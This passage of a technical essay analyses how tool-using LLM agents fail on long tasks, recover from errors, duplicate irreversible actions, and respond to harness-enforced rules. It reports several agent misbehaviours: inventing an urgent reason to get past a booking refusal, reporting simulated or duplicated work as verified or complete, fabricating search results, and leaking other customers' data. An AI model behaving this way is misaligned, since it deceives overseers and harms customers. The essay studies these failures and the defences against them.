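*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents are on long tasks. The shop could estimate its own hazards without such a theory by running the same cases many times and recording the first wrong call in each run.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a standard statistical method for such data to runs of up to 20 steps. Each step counts as one observation until the event occurs or the run reaches its limit, and a regression estimates how the chance of the event changes from step to step. In that paper, the event is a claim by the agent that ends its run. For the shop, the event would be the first wrong call.

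Running each case twice, over enough cases, would show whether errors come from hard cases or bad runs. With the shop's mix of easy and hard cases, 56 percent of 20-call runs are error-free, and both runs of the same case are error-free 51 percent of the time. If every case were equally hard and the agent misread the request at random in 44 percent of runs, both runs would be error-free only 31 percent of the time. The shop should give hard cases to its staff, but a second attempt would often work after a misreading.

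With more runs per case, the shop could also see how the hazard changes within a case:

| What is happening | Hazard across all cases | Hazard within one case |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and all cases are equally hard | Constant | Constant |
| Errors are independent, but some cases are harder | Falls | Constant |
| Some runs go badly from the start | Falls | Falls |
| Calls become riskier as the run goes on | Rises, unless differences between cases hide it | Rises |

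The first two rows assume that all calls in a case are equally difficult. The last column requires far more runs than the three, five or eight per task in the studies above. The shop would need about 280 runs of a single 20-call case to distinguish a hazard of 1 percent in the first ten calls from 2 percent in the last ten.

If the hazard did rise, the shop would still have to find out why. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths, and the shop could run a similar test from the middle of a case. It would select runs that were correct through call 10, give a fresh agent a short summary of the facts found so far, and let it make call 11. If the fresh agent made as many mistakes as the original agent, the difficulty would lie in call 11 itself. If it made fewer, the long history would be the likely cause, and the shop could reduce errors by shortening the context without removing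 any tools.

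## What happens after the first wrong call?

If the refund agent looks up the wrong Ana in its first call, the run contains an error, but whether the task fails depends on the later calls. The agent may notice that the account's email address isn't the one in Ana's message and search again, or it may send $38 to the wrong customer. If agents usually recover from their errors, they could complete most long tasks even though nearly every long run contains an error.

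### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates the value of recovery with a model in which a run is always in one of three states. A clean run contains no live error. A contaminated run contains an error that hasn't yet ruined the task, such as the wrong customer's record in the context. A failed run is beyond repair. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. (This b is a failure rate, not the branching factor.)

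If c is the share of runs that are clean and x the share that are contaminated, one more step gives

new c = (1 − q)c + rx

new x = qc + (1 − r − b)x

All runs start clean, and c + x is the share that has not failed. The paper's example sets q at 3 percent and b at 5 percent. Applying the two equations 100 times at different recovery rates gives these results:

| Recovery rate per step (r) | Runs with at least one error | Contaminations that end in recovery | Runs that have not failed after 100 steps |
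|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0% | 11% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 95% | 67% | 44% |
| 25% | 95% | 83% | 64% |

The second column is 1 − 0.97^100 in every row, because a run that recovers has still had an error. The third column is r/(r + b), the chance that recovery comes before failure. At a recovery rate of 25 percent, one contamination in six ends in failure. Since 3 percent of clean runs become contaminated at each step, about 0.5 percent of runs fail per step, and roughly 60 percent last 100 steps.

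Preventing errors can improve long-run survival as much as recovering from them, although the paper concludes that survival depends mainly on the recovery rate. The failure rate per step is approximately q × b/(r + b), so lowering the error rate q reduces it directly. With the values in the last row, doubling the recovery rate r to 50 percent raises survival from 64 to 77 percent, while halving q to 1.5 percent raises it to 79 percent. Voting before each call would lower q, and checking earlier results would raise r.

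The rates in this example are invented, and real ones are unlikely to stay constant. For the refund agent, b is close to zero during the lookups and close to one at `issue_refund`. If the agent finds the wrong Ana at its first call and issues the refund at its fourth, it has two calls in which to notice the mistake. With a 25 percent chance at each, it recovers in time in 44 percent of such runs. Ten more lookups before the refund would raise this to 97 percent, so a longer workflow could be safer if each lookup gave the agent a fresh chance to spot the mistake. That is doubtful when every lookup starts from the wrong account number and returns consistent facts about the wrong customer.

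### Do errors lead to more errors?

The three-state model also leaves out the possibility that one error makes others more likely. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for this effect in published runs of the Tool Decathlon, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. To avoid comparing strong models with weak ones or easy tasks with hard ones, Lee used the 515 model-task pairs that had both successful and failed runs.

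For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools that more than half of successful runs used, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. After a call off this path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too, over a baseline of 18.1 percent. Lee concludes that each deviation makes the next more likely and that the resulting drift causes failures.

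The causal argument compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, which rules out differences in ability and difficulty and leaves only random sampling. But random sampling affects everything in a run, including how the model reads a search result, and a misread result could cause both the off-path calls and the failure. Lee acknowledges that such a hidden factor is possible and proposes a test that splits runs at the same point, steers one copy back toward the usual tools, and leaves the other alone.

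The 22.7-point increase also has a more ordinary explanation. Agents often use one tool several times in a row, so an agent that reads five web pages with an unusual but suitable tool makes five consecutive off-path calls. Lee's regression adjusts for how often each run leaves the path overall, but not for streaks like this. The increase was 20.7 points in successful runs and 24.7 in failed ones, which suggests that most of the clustering is harmless.

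Lee's measure ignores arguments, so a wrong call can still be on the usual path. For example, an agent that finds the wrong Ana with `find_customer` and pays her with `issue_refund` never leaves the path. A call that does leave it may also be correct.

Lee found no clear difference in path-following between successful and failed runs during the first half of each run. The gap became clear only toward the end. Lee takes this as evidence of gradual drift, but some of the gap may be automatic, since a run that breaks down early never reaches the tools needed for the last steps. In one example, two runs by GLM-4.6 made the same first five calls. The successful run finished with its sixth call, while the other fetched a web page in a different format, made 32 more off-path calls and never wrote the required file. The missing `write_file` call lowers that run's path-following score, but it is also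 the failure the score is supposed to explain.

Lee estimates that a monitor could raise success by 8.8 points, from 44.9 to 53.7 percent, by restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark. Lee didn't restart any runs. The estimate comes from a regression and assumes that a restarted run would follow the path as closely as the same model's successful runs on that task. An ordinary second attempt would probably do worse. Runs in the 515 combinations succeeded 49 percent of the time, so if the restarted runs came evenly from all of them, the gain would be 4 or 5 points. A company also wouldn't know in advance which tasks its model can solve some of the time. In Lee's data, 65 percent of combinations failed all three times.

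### Mistakes planted in the context

To test more directly whether errors cause further errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers in their running-total task with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

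Even when the history contained no mistakes, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, an effect of the long context alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect. But their accuracy also fell as the share of mistakes planted in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

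Reasoning models didn't show the effect. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps didn't protect them in the same way. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reasoning models are trained to succeed at tasks rather than to continue text plausibly, and because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their previous answers.

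This result makes self-conditioning less of a concern for current agents, many of which use reasoning models, but it may not apply to tool calls. In the running-total task, the dictionary and all the words are still in the context, so a model doesn't have to rely on its old answers. The refund agent depends on what its earlier calls returned. If it looked up the wrong Ana, the context contains her record instead of the right one, and the agent can't get the right record by reasoning about the existing results.

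Sinha and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first was an instruction to recheck the previous total at every turn. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. The second remedy, showing the model only its most recent turns, worked better because fewer old mistakes remained in view. But it suits a running total, which can be updated from the last turn alone, better than a refund case, which also depends on earlier turns.

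To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent tests. They judged that about 20 percent of failures in GAIA, a set of research questions, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33 percent in WebShop and 48 percent in ALFWorld. These judgments are subjective and are based on agents repeating earlier mistakes, which can happen for other reasons, such as relying twice on the same misleading search result.

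### Evidence that agents don't use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports a study of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide the work. An annotator traced each failure to where it began. In the 88 runs from the larger of the study's two collections, the median failure began 18 percent of the way through the run. Across all 95 runs, the most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42 percent) and fabrications, such as an invented search result (26 percent).

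An early fault is consistent with Lee's finding that successful and failed runs look alike until late, because the two measures detect different things. A wrong belief can enter a run early without changing the choice of tools for a long time. For example, the refund agent with the wrong account number still makes the usual calls.

In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72 percent, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

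Noticing a problem didn't lead to a full repair either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents retried, replanned or otherwise responded in 34. No response fully removed the faulty state, though four removed part of it. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind the problem, so the same loop came back in another form. Returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in something they would have used again, such as the plan or task description.

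The finding that no response worked follows largely from how the researchers chose their cases. They studied only failed runs, and for each one they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which excluded any fault the agents had fully repaired. In most of the 11 runs where human labelers had marked an earlier step as decisive, the agents had made a real mistake at that step and then corrected it. The study therefore gives no recovery rate, which would also require successful runs, including those in which an agent noticed contrary evidence and changed course.

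The annotator was an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, and the researchers have no measure of how often a person would agree with its full records. The starting points it marked were within one step of the human labels in 59 percent of the 88 runs, although Claude and the human labelers weren't marking quite the same thing. Software problems also affected the sample. In 55 percent of one system's 29 runs, the harness produced the final answer after a crash. Multi-agent systems also have some faults that a single agent can't have, such as a manager passing on a garbled version of the task.

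### Calls that can't be undone

None of the 95 runs changed a system that other people use, so the study can't show what happens when an error has outside effects. Suppose `issue_refund` times out. The payment company may never have received the request, in which case Ana gets nothing if the agent gives up. Or the company may have paid her and lost only the confirmation, in which case trying again pays her twice, for a total of $76.

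*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents handle a lost confirmation. Agents attempted each case twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the fault. In 2,880 pairs of runs, they completed 83.5 percent of cases without the fault. They completed only 46.7 percent of those cases correctly with it. When the software repeated a call after any error, up to three times, 53.3 percent of runs produced a duplicate.

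Individual services varied widely around that average. Simple retries duplicated the action in every run of five of the 12 workflows, in 60 percent of runs of a subscription renewal, and in 35 percent of runs of a wire transfer. They never duplicated a database change, because the database rejected repeated changes. The main study also used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, although Sah and colleagues report a similar gap between normal and faulty runs for newer commercial models.

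Stronger models can avoid most duplicate actions when they can check what happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built LIMBO, a simulation of six services such as billing and email, and ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models. The agents were instructed to perform each action exactly once. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the leading models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of episodes, compared with 18 percent for weaker models. The leading models did better because they looked for the result before trying again.

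Checking didn't help when the original request was still on its way. The leading models looked for the result, found nothing, sent the request again and produced a duplicate in 56 percent of episodes. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem if the delay has no known limit. For example, Ana's refund request might be lost or just slow, and until a slow request arrives, every lookup returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always gets Ana her money must eventually resend a lost request. Since it can't tell the cases apart, it will also resend a slow one, and if the original then arrives, Ana is paid twice.

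If the longest possible delay is known and short, the agent can wait and then check. Otherwise, it needs support from the service, such as idempotency keys. An idempotency key is an identifier that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out only the first request with that key and ignores repeats. When every write tool in LIMBO accepted keys, agents used them in 98 percent of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key on a retry. In *UndoBench*, keys eliminated duplicates in the subscription and wire transfer workflows, but six of the 12 workflows had neither support for keys nor any other protection against repeats.

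LIMBO also shows that harm doesn't require a wrong call. In one type of fault, the network delivers a single request twice while the agent sees an ordinary success message. This led to duplicates in 74 percent of the leading models' episodes, and a model using a tool without keys could have done nothing differently. Across all faults, agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, so a company that relies on its agent's reports would miss most duplicates. These percentages apply to episodes in which the researchers deliberately caused a fault. The number of duplicates in a real shop would also depend on how often its payment requests time out.

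Restarting runs that seem to be going badly, as Lee suggests, can also cause duplicates. A restarted refund agent begins with a clean context, but any refund the first run issued is still in the bank's records. The new run may word its request differently, so a key calculated from the original request may no longer match. To restart safely, the new run needs a record of what the previous run did.

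### A mathematical limit on accumulated distortion

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They prove that errors in a chain of tool calls accumulate at most linearly, and say that this rules out an exponential blowup. Their measure is distortion, a score between 0 and 1 for how far each response departs from a set of correct facts. It combines a check for missing or wrong facts with a measure of similarity in meaning. D(T) is the total distortion after T calls. With probability at least 1 − η, it satisfies

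D(T) ≤ E[D(T)] + (1 + C)√(2T ln(1/η)), where C = α/(1 − βB)

E[D(T)] is the expected total, and α limits how strongly a response can affect later ones. β is the factor by which that influence shrinks at each step, and B is the number of later queries one response can directly influence. The proof requires βB to be less than 1, so that the effect of any response fades.

The linear growth follows from the definition, because a sum of T scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed T, however badly the agent performs. The proof adds a limit on how far the total can be from its expected value, and this limit grows only with the square root of T. For short chains, the limit excludes very little. Even if responses had no influence on each other, the formula would allow the total to exceed its expected value by 7.7 after ten calls, with 95 percent confidence. In the tests, the total after ten calls averaged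 about 5, and its maximum possible value is 10.

Linear growth in distortion is consistent with the product rule because the two describe different quantities. If 5 percent of calls are wrong, the average number of wrong calls also grows linearly, reaching three after 60 calls. If errors are independent, the chance of an error-free run falls exponentially, to about 5 percent after 60 calls. Neither figure measures how many tasks fail. For example, a wrong account number adds at most 1 to the total distortion, but it can send the whole refund to the wrong person.

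Fan and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chains of 10 to 60 calls, using tools that returned fixed, stored answers. Distortion grew steadily, by about 0.5 per call. But the researchers set the probability that each query would build on earlier ones, so the tests don't show how strongly queries depend on each other in ordinary use. They also report that distortion fell by 80 percent when they scored only similarity in meaning and dropped the fact check, but this change in scoring doesn't make the responses more accurate.

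The refund agent's account number determines the order it finds, the refund it issues and the email it sends, so the number's influence does not fade over these steps. The assumption that influence fades is reasonable for a series of loosely related questions. Fan and colleagues recommend checking against a reliable source about every nine steps, because at β = 0.7 the influence of a response falls below 5 percent by then (0.7^9 = 0.04). The refund agent would do better to check the account number just before it issues the refund, however many calls it has made.

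### The recovery rates that nobody has reported

Applying the three-state model to a real agent requires its recovery rate at each step for each type of error. None of these studies provides that for current agents. Lee measures whether one off-path call follows another, the study of 95 runs leaves out successful recoveries, and *UndoBench* and LIMBO report how whole runs end after an outside fault.

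Agents seem to notice some types of error much more often than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which agents flagged 91 percent of explicit errors that researchers had introduced into tool results, but only 59 percent of wrong values that looked plausible. To recover, an agent must also remove the error's effects. The paper also cites results for GPT-4, an older model, whose attempts to edit code eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall, but 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop is probably because difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

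The shop could avoid this problem by planting errors. It could take runs that are correct so far and change one result or argument, for example by swapping in the other Ana's record or inventing an order number, or it could remove the policy check. It would then let the agent continue with simulated payments and record at each later call whether the error remained, the agent had removed it, or the task had failed. Repeating this at different points would show whether recovery becomes harder as the context grows.

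The share of runs that eventually recover would not be enough, because it leaves out how long recovery takes. With a recovery rate of 25 percent per step and a failure rate of 5 percent, five-sixths of contaminated runs recover. The same share recovers if the rates are 5 and 1 percent, but an error then lasts about 17 steps on average instead of about three. If the refund agent has only two calls between finding the wrong Ana and paying her, it stops 44 percent of the wrong refunds with a 25 percent chance of recovery at each call, and 10 percent with a 5 percent chance.

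## Do structural constraints reduce errors in practice, and at what cost?

If the shop can't count on its agent to notice mistakes, the harness can block some of them before they happen. But blocking a call doesn't resolve Ana's case, because the agent still has to find the right call. Experiments on constraints therefore need to measure how many tasks agents complete as well as how many rules they break.

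### Ordering rules in customer service

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ordering rules on the retail and airline tasks of *τ-bench*, using a system called Agent-C that checks each tool call while the model is writing it. One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up a customer by email address, and only if that customer owns the order. When a call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model go back and write a different function name or argument. Providers of commercial models don't reveal all the token probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C rejects the whole call and asks for another.

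A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and followed the policy throughout:

| Model and tasks | Followed the policy without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
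| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

With Agent-C, every run followed the policy. The design guarantees this, so the success rates are more informative. They rose by about 30 percentage points for the Qwen models and by between 1.5 and 5 points for the two commercial models.

Ordering rules can only prevent failures in which the agent breaks a rule. Without Agent-C, Claude failed 23.5 percent of its retail runs, but in 16.5 percent it followed the policy and failed for some other reason. Qwen3-8B failed 88.7 percent of its runs and followed the policy in only 12.2 percent. The small model had much more to gain from ordering rules because it broke a rule in most of its failed runs.

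However, preventing a violation often didn't make the task succeed. Claude broke the policy in 30 percent of its airline runs. Agent-C prevented all these violations, yet the success rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Either Claude's next choices were also wrong, or it would have failed those tasks anyway.

The benefit was clearer when customers asked for something forbidden, such as the details of another person's order. On 17 retail tasks of this kind written by Kamath and colleagues, Claude carried out the harmful request in 29 percent of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. GPT-5's rate fell from 4 percent to zero.

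### After a refusal

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes what agents do when software blocks a call without suggesting another. In one task, a user asks for business class on a 90-minute flight. The company's manual forbids business class on flights under six hours unless there is an urgent reason, so the agent should book economy. The booking tool rejects the request with a message that an urgent reason is required, and agents without any guard often invent one. AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces explicit rules, blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs. In five runs, the agent never booked a flight.

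Before any runs, MENTOR uses language models to turn the written manual into formal rules about the order of calls, their arguments and unfinished duties, such as a booking the agent still has to make. During a run, it refuses calls that break a rule and suggests an alternative that complies, such as the same flight in economy. It also refuses to let the agent finish while a duty remains open, up to a limit on the number of calls. One version delivers all this as text, and a second also removes forbidden tool names and arguments from the tokens the model can choose.

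Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. On 51 banking tasks, the text version raised the pass rate from 0 to 76 percent for Llama 3.1, from 37 to 80 percent for Qwen3, and from 82 to 90 percent for Qwen3.6. Restricting tokens produced lower pass rates than the text version on these tasks (43, 63 and 84 percent), but it helped Llama 3.1 more on some other tasks. On four more sets of tasks, the text version raised the pass rate by 14 to 27 points for GPT-5.4 mini and by 3 to 14 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The standard errors are about 5 to 8 points, so some smaller gains may be due to chance.

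Those four sets come from a benchmark that the same researchers built, also by turning manuals into formal constraints, which may favor their method. MENTOR also combines a restriction with advice, and the overall scores don't separate their effects. Two systems with different advice could forbid the same calls and leave the same number of workflows reachable, yet an agent might finish its task under only one of them.

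A guard that makes mistakes can do more harm than having no guard. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge whether each call follows the policy. In one of Anand and colleagues' flight tasks, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it wrongly concluded that the agent first needed the user's confirmation. In Kamath and colleagues' retail tests, DynaGuard raised the share of Qwen3-32B's runs that followed the policy from 37.7 to 77.1 percent, but the success rate fell from 25.5 to 9.6 percent. Counting only violations would have made this look like an improvement, because an agent that does very little breaks few rules.

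### One tool for a whole procedure

The shop could avoid refusals by putting a fixed sequence inside a single tool. In *Beyond State Machines*, Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a procedure that gives a device on a mobile network its internet address. In their test case, the correct sequence has three calls: authorize the device, look up the address reserved for it, and record the assignment. In three versions, the model read the procedure in its instructions, in a database or in the request, then made the calls itself. In the fourth, the model only had to select one tool that ran the whole procedure. Four Qwen models ran each version 50 times.

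The single tool produced the fewest errors and the shortest running times. The model needed about two rounds of reasoning, one to call the tool and one to report the result, compared with four or five in the other versions. Most errors came from the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters), which sometimes called even the single tool more than once. The three larger models were already reliable on such a short sequence, so the single tool could not help them much. No model made all the right calls in the wrong order, the mistake an ordering rule would most obviously prevent.

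Garigipati and colleagues then asked the three larger models to call between 5 and 50 monitoring tools in sequence, out of 100 available. Two models were much less accurate by 20 calls. The third, a coding model with better tool-calling abilities, was nearly perfect up to 30 calls but much less reliable at 50. As the sequences grew, most failures came from runs stopping too early. An ordering rule would not prevent this, but a rule like MENTOR's, which blocks the run from ending while work remains, might. Because the models had to make every call themselves, the experiment doesn't show how much a single tool would help with long procedures, where such a tool should save the most work.

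A state machine leaves the model more freedom than a single tool does. StateFlow (2024) was an early example for language models, and *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) follows it in an agent that builds engineering simulations. The agent works on one planned step at a time and moves to the next only after checks pass. An engineer approves the plan and answers questions when the agent is uncertain or stuck. The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six test problems, with another agent playing the engineer.

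This example shows what developers build, but it doesn't prove that agents need the structure. Passing 16 of 18 runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 65 to 99 percent. The system rebuilds the agent's context at each change of state, and the shorter context may explain part of its success.

### Rules that exist only as text

If the shop only writes its rules in the agent's instructions, even a strong model sometimes breaks them. In one of Kamath and colleagues' retail tasks, the instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there.

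Agents can also stop treating a written rule as binding when one hands work to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewing agent that finds a document can't leave the company without security approval. The note to the next agent describes this approval as a formality. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but still asks for the document to be sent.

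Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such cases, and in all of them the first agent had correctly identified the obstacle. When the handoff stated that work must stop, what was missing, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime, no agent chose the forbidden action. Handoffs that deferred responsibility for the problem weakened the requirement in 76.7 percent of cases, and agents chose the forbidden action in 60.8 percent. Repeated compression weakened the requirement in 97.2 percent of cases, but agents chose the forbidden action in only 31.9 percent.

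These percentages don't measure how often ordinary handoffs go wrong. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers chose handoff conditions that might weaken a requirement. The receiving agent's policy was to trust the note and not to stop for caveats alone.

In a follow-up test, changing the text that agents read prevented most of these errors. Sun and colleagues replayed 64 notes, most of them weakened, in two setups each, and agents chose the forbidden action in 85.2 percent of the 128 runs. Restoring the missing details reduced this to zero. A strict instruction to check for authorization also reduced it to zero with the notes unchanged, and a milder instruction reduced it to 1.6 percent. An instruction can work well, then, if the agent receives it when it is about to act. However, 128 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 2 percent, by the 3/n rule.

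A rule enforced by the harness doesn't depend on the note or the prompt. Suppose a refund needs a manager's approval, and the note in Ana's case is "approval pending, should be fine". If the harness checks the shop's own records for the approval before it runs `issue_refund`, it won't refund the $38 without that approval, however the next agent interprets the note.

### Wrong rules and accidental ones

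Software enforces a rule exactly as someone wrote it, including any mistakes. Kamath and colleagues' formal version of the refund policy accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". The written policy requires the card to already exist in the customer's account, but the formal rule, taken by itself, doesn't check this, so an agent could follow it in every run and still break the policy. The rule they print for opening orders, taken by itself, is too strict because it accepts only customers whom the agent found by email address, although the policy also allows identification by name and zip code.

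The same constraint can catch a wrong value. Suppose the harness requires the order to belong to the customer whose email address appears in the message. An agent that searched by name and found the other Ana could no longer send her the $38. The rule works because it checks the order against separate evidence of who wrote the message.

Language models can help write the rules. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's notation, Qwen3-8B succeeded 42.1 percent of the time, the same rate as with the hand-written rules. Anand and colleagues found that their translation method needs a strong model. In their method, models write rules and test cases, then revise them until the rules and tests agree or the models reach a limit on attempts. As Anand and colleagues acknowledge, agreement doesn't prove that the rules capture the manual, since the rules and tests could contain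 the same misreading.

MENTOR also needs a separate language model to interpret free text in requests and tool results, and that model can misread the text. The most expensive one tested cost up to 1.2 cents per case on one benchmark. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it would not stop the refund agent from telling Ana something false, a common fault in the runs that *τ-bench* wrongly scored as successes.

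A constraint can even block every tool call by accident. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found this in a company's agent that had to answer in JSON, a data format that other programs can read. Several models could call tools and write JSON separately, but stopped calling tools when the system required both. Li and colleagues traced the problem in one program for running models, which enforced the format by giving every token that would break it a probability of zero at each position. The Qwen models' tool calls begin with an angle bracket, which the format rules excluded, so the models couldn't start a call.

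The faulty answers still passed the format check. GPT-OSS-20B returned empty lists, and Qwen3.5-122B filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results" without having searched. In some cases, even a setting that makes tool calls compulsory didn't help. Li and colleagues restored the calls by letting the model use its tools first and applying the format only to the final answer. They ran each model only five times per condition, but their explanation also rests on the fact that a token with zero probability can never appear.

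### Planning every call in advance

A model can also restrict its own later choices by writing a complete plan before its first call. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with choosing one call at a time, using four models and about 3,000 questions that required searching databases or documents. In the planning version, software ran the calls in order, and the model revised the plan only if a call failed.

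In most comparisons, planning the tool calls ahead was about as accurate as choosing them step by step, and it used far fewer input tokens. On one set of database questions, GPT-5-mini was right 90.1 percent of the time with a full plan and 91.2 percent step by step. The full plan used about 21,000 input tokens per question, compared with 97,000 for step by step, because the model didn't have to reread the tool descriptions and earlier results before every call.

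There were exceptions in both directions. On another set of questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.5 percent with full plans and 69.1 percent step by step. It repeated an identical call on 1.9 percent of these questions with full plans and on 29.3 percent step by step. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan pushes a model to try something new. But on questions that required several document searches, Qwen3-235B scored higher step by step, at 61.5 percent compared with 51.7 percent with full plans.

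Plans worked much better here than in *DisasterBench* or the robot-arm tests, where models could not revise them. But the model revised a plan only when a tool returned no valid result. If the refund agent planned all six calls and its search by name returned the other Ana, no call would fail, and the harness would refund her. The tools in these experiments only looked things up or reasoned about the results. A reasonable compromise for the shop would be to run the lookups from a plan and have the agent check their results before calling `issue_refund`.

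### Do stronger models still need rules?

In these comparisons, constraints eliminated a smaller share of the better models' failures. Agent-C eliminated 35 percent of Qwen3-8B's retail failures, but 17 percent of Claude's and 9 percent of GPT-5's. On the banking tasks, MENTOR eliminated 76 percent of Llama 3.1's failures and 44 percent of Qwen3.6's. These results partly support the argument that constraints make up for weak models and that developers will be able to drop them as models improve.

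But a model that completes more tasks doesn't necessarily break fewer rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more retail tasks than GPT-5, yet carried out the harmful request far more often when the customer was trying to cheat. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules. Larger models aren't always more reliable either. In the network experiment, the 35-billion-parameter model deteriorated sooner than the 9-billion-parameter one.

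As a model improves, a rule prevents fewer errors but blocks about as many correct calls. Suppose a rule blocks 80 percent of wrong calls and 0.5 percent of correct ones. With an error rate of 5 percent, it stops 40 wrong calls out of every 1,000 and blocks about 5 correct ones. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, it stops fewer than one wrong call per 1,000 and still blocks about 5 correct ones. The shop might then drop the rule for lookups but keep it for refunds, because staff can fix five wrongly blocked refunds more easily than they can recover money sent to the wrong customer.

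### Counting what the rules block

Existing comparisons often change several things at once. MENTOR adds refusals and suggestions together, and Agent-C gives the model more time. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per task with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it. A fair comparison would let the unrestricted agent spend the same extra time checking its work.

To separate these effects, researchers could give the same model the same tasks and budget under five conditions:

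- the policy appears only in the instructions;
- the harness repeats the relevant rule just before the agent acts;
- the harness refuses forbidden calls without explanation;
- the harness refuses them and suggests an alternative;
- a single tool carries out the fixed part of the procedure.

Researchers would also need to add the rules one at a time, since one rule might prevent most of the violations while another blocks most of the valid runs. People should check the agent's actions and its messages to the customer against the written policy, because checking them against the formal rules would miss any mistakes made in translating the policy into those rules.

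Success rates don't measure how many valid runs a rule blocks, because a wrongly blocked run is counted like any other failure. Researchers could estimate this number by taking unrestricted runs that reviewers judged correct and checking the recorded calls against the rules. If the rules would have stopped 12 of 400 correct runs, they block about 3 percent of the valid runs that the agent produces. The agent might still have succeeded by another route in some of those 12 cases, but researchers can only find out by running it with the rules in place. The tasks should also include cases that the rules' authors didn't have in mind, such as a customer who bought something without creating an account.

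Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Claude's improvement from 76.5 to 80.5 percent comes from 115 retail tasks with three runs each. Researchers would need about 1,700 independent runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small.
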